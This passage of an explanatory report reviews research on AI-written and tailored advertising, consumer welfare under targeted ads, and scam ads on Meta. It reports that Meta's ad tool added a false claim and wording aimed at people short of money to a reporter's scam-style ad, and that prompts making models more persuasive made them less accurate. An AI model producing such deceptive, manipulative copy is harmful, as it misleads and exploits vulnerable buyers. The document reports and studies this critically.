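El Fraihi and colleagues, whose delivery test found that an ad's text can shift its audience by up to 8 percentage points, also measured whether tailored text gets more engagement. They had three language models write ads for 20 *Guardian* articles, had one of the models score all the ads, and ran the highest-scoring ads for one travel article on Meta's platforms. They ran four campaigns, one each for women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people over 55. Each campaign tested a picture alone, with a general text, and with each of three tailored texts. The tailored texts adopted the group's supposed tone, added a theme such as nostalgia for older readers, or stressed the parts of the article most likely to interest the group.

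None of the three kinds of tailoring had a significant overall effect on the share of viewers who liked, shared, saved or commented on the ad. Among people over 55, a tone meant for their age group lowered engagement to 14%, from 19% for the general text. In a survey of 800 people shown the same ads, men, women and young adults all chose the general ad most often. Older participants thought people like them would prefer the age-matched tone, even though it had lowered engagement on the platform.

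The test was small. Each variant had a budget of €20 a day for three days and reached between 482 and 816 people. With about 600 viewers per variant and a fifth of them engaging, a test can reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven percentage points. Many advertisers would value a gain from 21% to 22%, but detecting it would take about 26,000 viewers per variant. The result is good evidence against a large effect of tailoring by age and sex for this one article, but it can't exclude a small one.

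It also isn't a true randomised trial, because Meta's delivery algorithm chooses which members of each group see the ad. Suppose keen readers engage with 30% of ads and casual readers with 10%, whatever the text. If the tailored ad's audience is 60% keen readers and the general ad's is 50%, their engagement rates will be 22% and 20%, even though the tailoring persuaded nobody. The algorithm's choices can also hide a real advantage. El Fraihi and colleagues take this criticism from a 2025 paper by Boegershausen and others. That paper also covers Google's tests, so the criticism may apply to the shampoo and outdoor-activity ads too. It doesn't apply to the WhatsApp experiment, where no algorithm chose among the recipients.

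Meanwhile, tailored ads got engagement for less money on Meta's system. For young adults, each engagement cost €0.10 with the ad in their own tone and €0.13 with the general one, and some kind of tailored ad was cheapest in every group. Advertisers who watch costs will therefore keep tailoring ads even if it doesn't affect what viewers think.

### Tailoring with real money at stake

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested the effects of AI authorship and tailoring separately. Across two experiments, about 1,300 Americans each read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities. People wrote three of the posts, and AI wrote the other three. Each set of three had one general post, one tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to a very different person. Participants then divided a ten-cent bonus among the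 six charities and themselves.

AI wrote the more effective appeals in both experiments. In the first, its posts received an average of 14.2% of the bonus, against 12.7% for posts by people trained in behavioral science. In the second, they received 13.3%, against 10.5% for posts by members of the public competing for a prize. None of the human writers was a professional fundraiser. Tailoring had a less consistent effect. It made no significant difference in the first experiment, but in the second a tailored post received 13.7% of the bonus and a general one 11.1%, a relative gain of nearly a quarter, worth about a quarter of a cent. The AI posts were the same in both experiments, so either the gain was partly due to the new human writers or the effect is unstable.

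Posts tailored to the wrong person did worse than general posts on some measures. In the second experiment, AI posts scored 0.65 for likes when general, 0.68 when tailored correctly and 0.46 when tailored wrongly, on a scale from −1 to 1. Correct tailoring therefore added 0.03 and wrong tailoring lost 0.19, so an advertiser interested in likes would have to profile people correctly about 86% of the time for tailored posts to match general ones. This is close to a worst case, because the wrongly tailored posts got nearly everything about the reader wrong. They still raised about as much in donations as general posts did.

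The six posts competed for a fixed bonus, so a gain for one charity mostly came from the others. Product ads often work the same way. A tailored ad that moves a sale from one jacket firm to another may not benefit the customer at all.

### What studies of political persuasion add

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated how much they agreed with a set of statements, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. In some conversations, the model had information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and their written reasons for it. Others used models the researchers had trained on personal data, including age, sex and political party.

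Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added as much as one point. A plain instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points, and telling the model to use many facts and pieces of evidence added another 2.29, about five times the average gain from personalisation. Instructions based on psychological theory, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain one. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which would be a serious problem if it also holds for chatbots that sell things.

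Other research is more favorable to tailoring. *Tailored to you* (2026) recounts that Sandra Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than general ones, including on how much people said they would pay. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) summarizes how Matz and Jacob Teeny explain the weaker results in other studies. They argue that someone who doesn't think of herself mainly as a woman, or as a 60-year-old, has no reason to find an ad for women or 60-year-olds more convincing. They say researchers should use deeper traits instead, such as personality or moral outlook.

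This could explain why El Fraihi and colleagues found no effect, since they tailored only by age and sex. It fits the British results less well, because using people's own reasons for an opinion still added less than a point, and few kinds of information are more relevant. The two sides also measured different things, since Matz's team relied partly on how persuasive people judged a message to be and on what they said they would pay. The evidence is also thin. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation.

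Tailoring a message to a person's state at that moment may turn out to persuade better than tailoring it to a profile. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, secretly gave a chatbot data on listeners' heart rates and pupils. Listeners moved towards the chatbot's view in 53% of conversations when it had the data and 26% when it did not. Only 24 people took part, and the chatbot also had extra instructions about choosing its tone, so the result justifies further research but can't be relied on yet.

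The small effect of adjusting rhetoric to the listener probably applies to shopping too, since nothing about it seems specific to politics, but the size of the overall effect does not. The political conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and even a single 200-word message was considerably less persuasive than a conversation with the same model. A banner ad gets a few seconds and has no room for 25 facts. It also has to change what people do with their money, while a survey participant can change an opinion without spending anything.

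Tailoring can also change more in shopping than in politics, because an advertiser with data can change the offer itself. In the British experiments, the position argued on each issue was chosen in advance, and the model could adjust only how it argued. An ad for a jacket can tell a cyclist that it is long at the back or a hiker that it packs small, and facts like these are the kind of content that persuaded people best. The WhatsApp videos similarly used purchase histories to decide which product to mention. That may be why they did so much better than ads that only changed their tone, although it also means they tested how well the products suited the customers as much as how well the ads persuaded them.

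### More clicks without more purchases

Most of these results concern clicks or stated preferences, and clicks can rise without sales rising. Jobson, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles*, ran a randomised test on over a million people who had stopped visiting the Japanese marketplace Mercari, where the researchers work. Everyone received an email recommending items chosen for them. Half the emails had a standard title naming the first item, and half had an AI-written title summarising the selection. The AI-written titles raised clicks on the items by 24% but did not measurably change the share of all recipients who bought something.

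In the jacket example, 1,000 showings bring 20 clicks and five buyers. If clicks rise by 24% to about 25 and there are still five buyers, the conversion rate falls from 25% to 20%. This can easily happen, because the people most likely to buy would have clicked anyway, and a livelier title mainly attracts people who are just curious. An advertiser who pays by the click then pays more for the same five sales.

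Finding no measurable change doesn't rule out a small one, however. Purchases are so rare that even Mercari's test had a margin of error of roughly nine percent either way, so it would have missed a 5% rise in buyers. Exner and colleagues had the same difficulty. Among ads meant to sell something, those with AI images had a somewhat higher conversion rate per click than those with human-made images, but the difference could have been due to chance.

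The extra clicks don't show harm either. Five more people looked at a jacket and left, which took perhaps a minute each, and one of them may have learned something useful. An ad can also do harm without getting more clicks, if the same number of people click but arrive with a false belief about what they are buying.

### How large the effect is likely to be

Tailoring the words of an ad probably increases purchases by between zero and a few percent when the product and the person stay the same. Two large field experiments support this. *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (2025) describes a three-week trial with 6.4 million users of an app, in which messages with personalised content, timing and frequency raised conversion by less than 0.5%. Even that may overstate the effect of tailoring, because the messages were sent in addition to the usual ones, and some of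 the gain could come from people hearing from the app more often. The AI-written push messages that Fang and colleagues tested raised the share of people who bought by 3.0%, or by 7 to 8% among those who actually received one, if the platform chose the recipients at random. These gains include any advantage AI has as a writer, as well as the effect of tailoring. The WhatsApp experiment suggests that gains can be larger when an advertiser uses data to decide what to offer, but the evidence for that is about clicks, not purchases.

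The 20% gain in the jacket example therefore looks optimistic. With a 5% gain, Δ falls from 0.1 to 0.025 percentage points, and the smallest audience worth its own ad quadruples, from 50 people to 200 for a $1 ad and from 25,000 to 100,000 for a $500 ad. A minimum of 100,000 would rule out most groups. Tailoring costs so little that it can become universal even if it is only slightly persuasive.

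All the language and image models known to have produced these results are older than those in use in late 2026.

| Study | What AI produced | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Exner and colleagues | Pictures for banner ads | Stable Diffusion 2 |
| Meguellati and colleagues, personality | One-line ads | GPT-3.5 |
| Meguellati and colleagues, general principles | Ads with text and pictures | GPT-5, Sonnet 4, Llama 4, Midjourney |
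| El Fraihi and colleagues | Tailored and general ad texts | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Jobson and colleagues | Email titles | GPT-4o mini |
| Caffier and colleagues | Donation appeals | GPT-4.5 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political conversations | 19 models, up to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 |

Newer models very likely make better ads. In Meguellati and colleagues' studies, GPT-3.5's ads did about as well as human-written ones and its successors' ads did clearly better, although the task also changed. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with ten times the computing power shifts opinions by another 1.6 points. It's less clear that newer models make tailoring more valuable, because they also improve the general ad that the tailored one has to beat. In the British experiments, personalisation never added as much as one point, even in the study that used the largest models.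 A current model with someone's full purchase history might do better, but none of these experiments has tested one.

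## Do targeted ads leave buyers better or worse off?

If tailored ads raise purchases by a few percent, the extra buyers may resemble Anna, who gained from her jacket, or Ben and Carla, who lost. Three research teams have tried to measure how targeted ads affect consumers, but none measured the effect of AI-made ads specifically. Two collected their data before generative tools were common in advertising. The third began in mid-2024, so its participants probably saw some AI-made ads, but the researchers did not separate these from the rest.

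The three studies' findings about sellers, prices and the number of ads people see should also apply to AI-made ads, because replacing a photographer with an image generator doesn't by itself change any of these. The findings may not apply if cheaper ad production changes the mix of sellers or the number of ads. The studies provide no evidence on misleading AI pictures, or on whether tailored wording leads people into purchases they regret.

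### Targeted ads against search results

*Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2022) compared advertised products with products buyers could have found for themselves. The researchers sent 487 people in the United States to websites from a list of 129 that showed ads based on browsing history. Each participant copied the links from three ads for physical products. Research assistants then searched Google for similar products, using the ad's description, and picked a competing product from the first page of results. Usually at least a week later, participants rated the products from their own ads, the competing products, and products from ads that other participants had seen. The final sample had 1,169 products of each kind.

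This draft contains three price comparisons, which don't all point the same way.

| What the researchers compared with the ad | Average result | Equivalent for a jacket advertised at $90 |
|---|---|---|
| A similar product from search | Search was 10% cheaper | About $81 |
| The identical product, average price in search | The ad was 7.75% cheaper | About $98 |
| The identical product, lowest price on the first page of search | The ad was 7.9% dearer | About $83 |

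The 10% price gap is hard to interpret because the cheaper of two similar products may also be of lower quality. Participants thought the products from search were more reasonably priced, but they expected the advertised products to be of higher quality. The search result was cheaper in only 53% of pairs.

Comparing identical products avoids this problem. The team could do this for 609 items, which had an average of nearly five other sellers. Advertised prices were higher only in comparison with the cheapest seller, though the draft's abstract says simply that ads carried higher prices for identical products. The lowest of five prices will usually be below any single price chosen beforehand, even if ads are no more expensive than other offers. A buyer who takes the ad does better than one who picks a seller at random, but worse than one who checks them all. For a $44 product, the median price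 in the study, checking would save about $3.20. That is worth about six minutes of searching to someone who values their time at $30 an hour.

The results on sellers are less favorable to ads. The Better Business Bureau, which grades American businesses from A+ to F, had given an F to many more of the sellers in ads than of those in search results. Average ratings on the review site SiteJabber were close, at 3.41 stars out of five for sellers in ads and 3.53 for those in search results. The typical advertiser was only slightly worse, but a buyer who clicked on an ad was more likely to end up with a very bad seller. More of the sellers in ads also had no grade from the Bureau, which may only mean that they were new.

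Ads gave smaller sellers more exposure than search did. Twenty websites supplied half of the search results but only 35% of the ads, and a typical seller in search had about seven times as many monthly visits as a typical seller in ads. AI is most likely to affect buyers by bringing in more little-known sellers, good and bad.

A 2023 version of *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* added a second experiment with 493 people, which replicated the first. It also estimated consumer surplus, using a standard formula that the 2022 draft sets out:

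expected surplus = ln(1 + e^V) / α + a constant

V is a product's predicted appeal to a participant, based on its price, relevance, expected quality and similar ratings. α is the value of an extra dollar, which converts the result into money, and the constant drops out when comparing two products. Random products gave the lowest surplus. Search results gave slightly more than targeted ads after the researchers accounted for seller quality.

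The formula uses what people said before they owned anything, so it would have counted Carla's purchase as a gain. Sellers' quality matters partly because it helps predict disappointments like hers. *Is behavioral advertising good for consumers?* (Price, 2023), written for a publishers' trade body, reports that participants in the second experiment saw the sellers' ratings and were more willing to buy from higher-rated ones. Someone who sees an ad without a rating can't act on that preference.

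### Would the buyer have searched at all?

A defender of targeting could object that the comparison unfairly favors search. The research assistants found a competing jacket only because they knew from the ad to look for jackets. Anna wasn't planning to buy one, so without the ad she wouldn't have searched.

In the second experiment, participants found the products in their own ads more relevant than random products, but mainly because they had already searched for them. In slides that Schnadower Mustri and colleagues presented in 2024, the difference disappeared once they controlled for earlier searches. Much of the targeting therefore seems to have reminded people of things they already wanted. *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2026) cites a similar finding from a field experiment by Frick, Belo and Telang, in which ads worked best on people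 who were already likely to buy. Reminders can be useful, but they save buyers less searching than ads that introduce them to products they didn't know about.

The study probably understates how well targeting works for most people. Of the 487 participants in the first experiment, 385 used at least one privacy tool, such as an ad blocker or an opt-out, so advertisers may have known less about them than usual. The study used display ads on websites that didn't require a login. Facebook knows much more about its users, and the researchers warn that their results may not extend to social media or phones. Nobody in the study bought anything, and participants' average interest in buying was well below neutral for all three kinds of product.

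### Facebook with and without ads

In 2013 Meta began keeping ads out of the Facebook feed, the main stream of posts, for a random 0.5% of users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used this to compare how much people with and without ads valued Facebook. The study covered 53,083 people, some of whom had gone years without an ad in their feed.

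The survey ran in 13 countries in March and April 2022. Each person was offered one of nine amounts between $5 and $100, chosen at random, to deactivate Facebook for a month. The share of people who refuse each amount shows how much people value the service, and the amount that half would refuse is the median willingness to accept. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told participants that some of those who said yes would get a real offer. 113 people stayed off Facebook for the month and were paid.

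The median was $31.95 for people without ads and $31.04 for people with them. The difference of about 90 cents could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from ads making Facebook worth $3.06 a month less to the median user to ads making it worth $1.25 more. (A draft of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues labels the interval the other way round, but that doesn't fit the two medians.)

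In a 2024 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that ads do not reduce Facebook's value to the median user by more than 10%. That limit is fairly tight relative to Facebook's value to users, but less so relative to what the ads earn. At the time, Facebook's monthly revenue per user was $5.12 in Europe and $16.10 in the United States and Canada. A loss of $3.06 a month would be 60% of the European figure and 19% of the North American one.

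Four of the seven authors worked for Meta and had a financial interest in it, and a fifth was employed there during the research. The other two had received unrestricted gifts from the company. The team publicly registered the survey but not the underlying experiment. The study's main strength is that it kept ads away from a random sample of Facebook users for nine years, which was possible only with Meta's involvement, and that involvement also created the conflict of interest.

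Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign that the people who disliked ads most had quit Facebook before the survey, which would have made ads look less harmful. The median user had been on Facebook for more than 11 years in both the group with ads and the group without them, and the medians differed by only 11 days. Of those who saw the invitation, only 3.1% completed the survey in the group without ads and 2.4% in the group with them. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences in who responded, but the results were similar without the weights.

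The study measured how much people valued Facebook. It did not measure their purchases, which the researchers consider an ambiguous sign of welfare. But without purchase data, the study can't show whether people bought good products or bad ones.

The experiment also measures only the effect of one person losing ads while everyone else keeps them. It can't measure how prices, products and the posts themselves might change if all ads disappeared from Facebook. It also can't separate the effect of targeting from the effect of advertising, since everyone who saw ads saw targeted ones.

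### Replacing targeted ads with other people's

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) separated the two without Meta's help in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*. They recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who installed an extension in their desktop browsers. After recording normal use for six weeks, the extension hid most ads for one group and replaced ads for another with ones Facebook had chosen for other users. Each group had its own comparison group. In the comparison group for replaced ads, the extension swapped every ad for itself, so that any side effects of the software would be the same in both groups.

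Hiding ads cut ad load by 82% but raised time on Facebook by only 6%, or 0.65 minutes a day. That increase was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was when the researchers reduced the influence of extreme values. Dividing 6% by 82% gives a sensitivity of about 0.07, so 10% fewer ads would add less than 1% to the time people spend. Similarly, in Meta's experiment, users who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than users who didn't.

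Replacing targeted ads sharply reduced clicks. Active time showed no clear change in the first six weeks, but fell by 13%, or 1.7 minutes a day, over about 19 weeks. People may notice only gradually that their ads have become less interesting, which would explain the delay. The drop in active time is a somewhat fragile finding, because with a more cautious calculation of the margin of error, it was statistically significant only when the researchers also reduced the influence of extreme values.

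Neither hiding nor replacing ads measurably changed willingness to accept. The result for hidden ads agrees with the Meta study, but it adds little evidence because the sample was much smaller and the estimates were much less precise.

People on Facebook thus seem to tolerate well-matched ads and dislike badly matched ones. That supports the claim that users gain from targeting, but the experiment may overstate the gain. The replacement ads had been chosen for someone else, so a young man might have seen an ad for a retirement home. A platform that couldn't target would more likely show ads with broad appeal, or ads related to the posts around them. On the other hand, the extension couldn't replace video ads and some other formats, so participants still saw some targeted ads.

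The sample probably also tolerated ads better than most people. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited participants through Facebook ads, which excluded people who blocked ads there and favored people who click on them. Meta's experiment covered a random sample of users, including those on phones, and found a similar result on time, which suggests that the recruitment method did not greatly distort the first finding. There is no similar check on the results for the replaced ads.

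### Paying with attention

Someone may dislike every ad on Facebook and stay because all their friends are there, so continued use doesn't prove that the ads do users no harm. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues treat ad load like a price, except that users give up attention instead of money. Their model implies that a platform earns most by showing more ads to the people least likely to leave because of them.

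Facebook's behavior fits the model. Ads made up about 13% of the average participant's feed, and two-thirds of the daily variation in this share, the ad load, came from lasting differences between users. Age was the strongest predictor of ad load. Users whom the researchers predicted to be less sensitive to ads had an ad load nearly two percentage points higher than the more sensitive ones. Low sensitivity can mean that a person hardly minds ads, or that they have no alternative to Facebook and see more ads as a result.

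The team also simulated Facebook charging a subscription fee instead of showing ads. They estimated how fewer ads would change each participant's time on Facebook and willingness to accept, and calculated the most profitable fee, accounting for the network being worth less to users when others leave. Profits were about the same under both models, but consumer surplus was higher with ads because a fee drove away many more users than ads did. When users could choose between ads and a subscription, about 17% subscribed and total surplus hardly changed.

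This depends heavily on the assumed ratio of willingness to pay to willingness to accept. To predict who would pay, the researchers multiplied willingness to accept by 0.05, the typical ratio in an earlier study of Facebook. A user who would want $40 to give up the service for a month would then pay at most $2 to keep it. If the right ratio were 0.5, the same user would pay up to $20, and a subscription would look much better. People often resist paying for things they are used to getting free, but it's unclear whether that resistance shows what the service is worth to them.

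The simulation also provides little support for micro-targeting. When the researchers broke down the difference in consumer surplus between the two models, they found that most of it came from replacing ads with a fee and much less from ending targeting. Targeting mattered more for Facebook's profits, because it lets the company charge advertisers different prices for different users. Untargeted ads might therefore preserve most of the benefit to users, if they earned enough to pay for the service.

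### Which losses each measure can detect

These results may mean that people mind ads very little and benefit when the ads match their interests. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues lean toward this reading, writing that the dominance of advertising "does not appear to reflect consumer exploitation." But time spent and how much people value Facebook could also be the wrong things to measure, because a person can enjoy Facebook and still buy bad jackets through it.

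Anna's gain, Ben's overpayment and Carla's later regret over her jacket show what each measure would pick up.

| Measure | Anna's gain | Ben's overpayment | Carla's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | Only if she comes back for more ads | No | Only if it puts her off Facebook |
| Willingness to accept for Facebook | Only if she credits Facebook | No, because he doesn't know | Only if she blames Facebook |
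| Price compared with search | No | Yes | No |
| Stated interest in buying | Yes | No | No, it counts as a gain |
| Satisfaction a month later | Yes | No | Yes |

No single measure detects all three, and the measures used in the Facebook studies can miss gains as well as losses. If ads have led millions of people like Anna to products they love, willingness to accept will reflect that benefit only if they think of those products when deciding what Facebook is worth to them.

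A rough calculation shows how easily the Meta study could miss losses from bad purchases. Suppose a Facebook user buys a $44 product through an ad every two months, and could each time have found something just as good for 10% less. The user loses $2.20 a month. If the user knew this and valued Facebook $2.20 less as a result, the change would still fall within the study's confidence interval. A user who didn't know wouldn't value Facebook any less. On these assumptions, though, the harm to a typical buyer is modest, at about $26 a year.

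A median could also hide larger losses that fall on a few people. Suppose ads cost one user in twenty $60 a month and do nothing to anyone else. The average loss would be $3 a month, but the median would barely move. The median is a sensible measure of the ordinary user's experience, but it is poorly suited to detecting harm to people with gambling problems or large debts.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and both suggest that targeted ads suit people better than untargeted ones. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues found that targeted ads offered people more than random products did, while Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that people clicked less when they saw ads meant for others. The results seem to conflict mostly because the studies compared targeted ads with different things. A targeted ad can be better than a random one and no great nuisance in a feed, yet still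 no better than a short search. In slides on the Facebook study, Collis lists exposure to higher-priced products as one way that poorly targeted ads could harm consumers and cites Schnadower Mustri and colleagues for it, so the Facebook team evidently doesn't see the two findings as contradictory either.

The first reading is well supported on attention, since two very different experiments found that removing ads changes people's use of Facebook only slightly. It has much less support on purchases, which neither experiment tracked. The second reading is right to point out this omission, but the evidence that targeted ads lead to bad purchases is indirect. It comes from products that people rated without buying, on websites other than Facebook, and the clearest difference was in the share of badly rated sellers. Targeted ads probably leave the average buyer slightly better off than random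 ads would, but slightly worse off than a careful search would.

### The experiment that would decide

A study now under way comes close to what's needed. In *Advertising and the Cost of Search*, Acquisti, Cheyre and Firullo (2026) plan to follow 1,200 American internet users for three months each. They randomly assign participants to browse without display ads, with ads based only on the page they are viewing, or with ordinary targeted ads, and record their searches, purchases, item prices, returns, and satisfaction with what they bought. They had no results when they registered the analysis in August 2026.

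Unlike the earlier studies, this design can separate the effect of ads from the added effect of personal data. Comparing the first group with the others measures the effect of ads, and comparing targeted ads with page-based ones measures what personal data adds. The researchers also distinguish purchases people had already set out to make from those that began with a click on an ad. Searches should get shorter if ads mainly help people finish what they started, and more shopping should begin with an ad if ads mainly create new wants. In the second case, buyers' later satisfaction will help show whether those wants were worth having.

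Related experiments with ad blockers have had mixed results. In a field experiment by Acquisti and others, people who installed an ad blocker reported fewer regretted purchases. *The Impact of Ad-Blockers on Product Search and Purchase Behavior*, a laboratory study, found that blocking page-based ads made no significant difference to prices paid or satisfaction.

With 400 people per group, the new study can reliably detect only fairly large effects, such as a change of roughly 40% or more in the share of shopping sessions that end in a purchase. The study also has no group that sees AI-tailored ads, so it can't show whether AI makes targeting better or worse for buyers.

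An experiment on that question would randomly assign people to see one of three kinds of AI-made ad. The first group would see general ads. The second would see ads for the same products, with the wording and pictures tailored to each person. The third would see tailored ads for products that the system also chose using personal data. The same AI model would have to make all the ads. A browser extension like the one Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues built could probably insert the ads without a platform's cooperation.

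The researchers would record what people bought and paid, and check on the same day what the same or a similar product cost elsewhere. This would reveal losses like Ben's. To find losses like Carla's, they would ask buyers after a month what the product was now worth to them. They would also have to add up gains and losses for everyone assigned to a group, including people who bought nothing, because tailored ads change who buys and comparing only the buyers would compare different kinds of people.

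Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 20% of people who see general ads regret at least one purchase over three months, and tailored ads raise that share to 22%. Detecting the difference with the usual reliability would take about 6,500 people in each group, sixteen times as many as in the study now under way.

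## When do AI-made ads deceive or exploit people?

Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, according to the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency. That is about $8 per adult, which would hardly show in the averages that the Facebook studies measured, but some people lose far more. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) describes a man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings to a scammer. More people are reporting losses of $100,000 or more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

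### How much of the fraud is due to AI?

Different agencies' totals overlap, so adding them together would count some victims twice. The FBI figures below come from PPC Land's account of the bureau's annual report. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from Information Age's *Australians are dodging scams but losing more money* (2026) for Australia, Chua's *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* (2026) for Singapore, and the news agency 香港中通社's *香港上半年錄逾2萬宗騙案損失35億港元* (2026) for Hong Kong.

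| Reported losses | Period | Amount | Link to ads or AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fraud, FTC | 2025 | $15.9 billion | All scams, however they began |
| Scams that began on social media, FTC | 2025 | $2.1 billion | Over 40% of victims had ordered something they saw in an ad |
| Internet crime, FBI | 2025 | $20.9 billion | $893 million in complaints that mention AI |
| Australia | First half of 2026 | A$554 million | All scams, however they began |
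| Singapore | First half of 2026 | S$411 million | All scams, however they began |
| Investment scams, Hong Kong | First half of 2026 | HK$1.66 billion | About 97% involved fake experts advertising on social media |

None of these figures isolates AI-made ads. The FBI's comes closest, but its analysts counted a case as involving AI only when the victim mentioned it, which leaves out everyone who never realised that a video was fake. But the figure also includes all the money lost in the cases they counted, even if a scam would have worked just as well with a doctored photograph. The $893 million, about 4% of the total, could therefore be higher or lower than the losses AI added.

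Reported losses are also only part of the total. The FTC cites a study in which 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau. Dividing the $2.1 billion in reported losses by that rate gives about $44 billion, but people are probably more likely to report large losses than small ones, so the true figure should be lower.

The timing suggests that AI did not start the problem. Reported losses to social media scams more than quadrupled from $261 million in 2020 to $1.2 billion in 2022, when few people had access to generative AI, and then rose by about three-quarters to $2.1 billion in 2025. The pandemic, which pushed shopping online, may explain much of the early jump, and losses might have levelled off afterwards without AI. Singapore's losses fell by at least 18% in the year to mid-2026, while AI tools were improving, so other influences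 can outweigh whatever AI adds.

AI makes scam ads quicker to produce and replace. Someone selling jackets that don't exist once had to steal a photograph from a real shop, which a suspicious buyer could trace. Now the seller can generate a picture that has no original to find. According to the FBI report, investment scams also use AI-made videos of celebrities and executives. Consultants hired by Meta found that fraudsters use AI to forge documents in case Meta tries to verify their identities.

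Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads in October 2026. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one ad in the suit promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. Running many versions helps a scammer because when reviewers remove one, the others can keep running. The scammer may have made them with AI, but could also have used a simple template.

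### A reporter's test, and Meta's own estimates

A test by Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz shows more clearly what AI adds. His account is included in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In November 2025 he placed ads on Facebook and Instagram asking whether people wanted a 10% weekly return, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's Advantage+ tool suggested ten variants. One included the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a steady weekly income from a "proven system".

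Horwitz had written only a question, to avoid making a false claim. The tool added one and worded it to appeal to people short of money. It also proposed running all ten variants and shifting his budget to the ones that performed best. He declined and ran his own versions, which reached more than 20,000 people and brought over three dozen inquiries. The test therefore shows that Meta's tool would write copy for a scam, but not that this copy would have drawn in more people than his did.

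Much of what makes this fraud possible has little to do with AI. According to internal documents that Reuters obtained, Meta projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion. It estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, roughly four for each person using its apps, and that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta banned an advertiser only if Meta's systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and it charged other likely scammers more for their ads.

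Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it included many legitimate ads and that the true share was lower, but declined to give a new figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. He said the higher charges had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced revenue in Meta's tests.

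Meta's estimates imply a price of about $1.30 per thousand showings of a high-risk scam ad. At that price, a swindler who takes $1,000 from each victim and delivers nothing breaks even with one victim in nearly 800,000 showings. The jacket firm, which earns $20 on each sale, would need one buyer in about 16,000 showings to break even. A scam can therefore survive even if almost everyone ignores its ad. Cheap ad variants make it easier to find the few people who respond. A surcharge will tend to drive out first the scams that take the least from each victim.

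### How optimising for sales can exploit people

People who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, according to the same documents, because Meta's system selects ads to fit a person's interests. Under the auction formula, the same thing could happen with a legal product. Suppose a betting company bids $50 for each new deposit, and its ad earns 2 cents for quality. For a viewer who rarely bets, Meta's models estimate a 0.05% chance of a deposit, so the ad's total value is 4.5 cents and it loses to the jacket ad at 12 cents. For a man who has opened three betting ads after midnight this week, the estimate is 1% and the total is 52 cents, so he sees the ad. If he clicks, the next estimate goes up. Because the estimates are based on his behavior, the ad can reach him even if the models have no category for problem gamblers.

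Ad targeting can exploit people through the same process that shows jackets to cyclists. A strong interest and a compulsion can look identical in the data, since both produce clicks and purchases. Someone sinking into debt may respond unusually well to loan offers, and someone with an eating disorder to diet plans, so the system would count both as good matches.

AI-made variants could make this worse. If a tool writes ten versions of the betting ad and one suggests winning back last night's losses, that version will probably do best among people chasing losses. The delivery algorithm would then show it to more of them. The betting company might see only that one version brought in more deposits.

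It's much less clear how often this happens. For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), Muhammad Ali and colleagues collected over 32,000 ads from 132 Facebook users over three months. Older people and members of minority groups were especially likely to see problematic ads, such as scams and clickbait. For 22% of those ads, the advertiser had set no specific targeting, so the team inferred that Facebook's delivery algorithm was partly responsible. The audit predates the wide use of generative ad tools and didn't record what people bought. For gambling, debt and dieting in particular, the case for harm rests mostly on reasoning about how the system works.

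Recent lawsuits make stronger claims, but these are allegations. *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) alleges that Meta steers fraudulent ads to the most vulnerable victims. *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads* (Richards, 2026) describes a class action alleging that people who have already lost money to scams see ads for fake services that promise to recover it. Recovery scams are common. The FBI received reports of $1.4 billion in losses to them in 2025, though that figure isn't limited to scams that reached victims through ads.

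MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that Meta, in one lawsuit over scam ads, has argued that its terms of service don't promise to keep all misleading content away from users. That argument is about Meta's obligations to its users, and it doesn't settle whether its ad system sends more scams to some people than to others.

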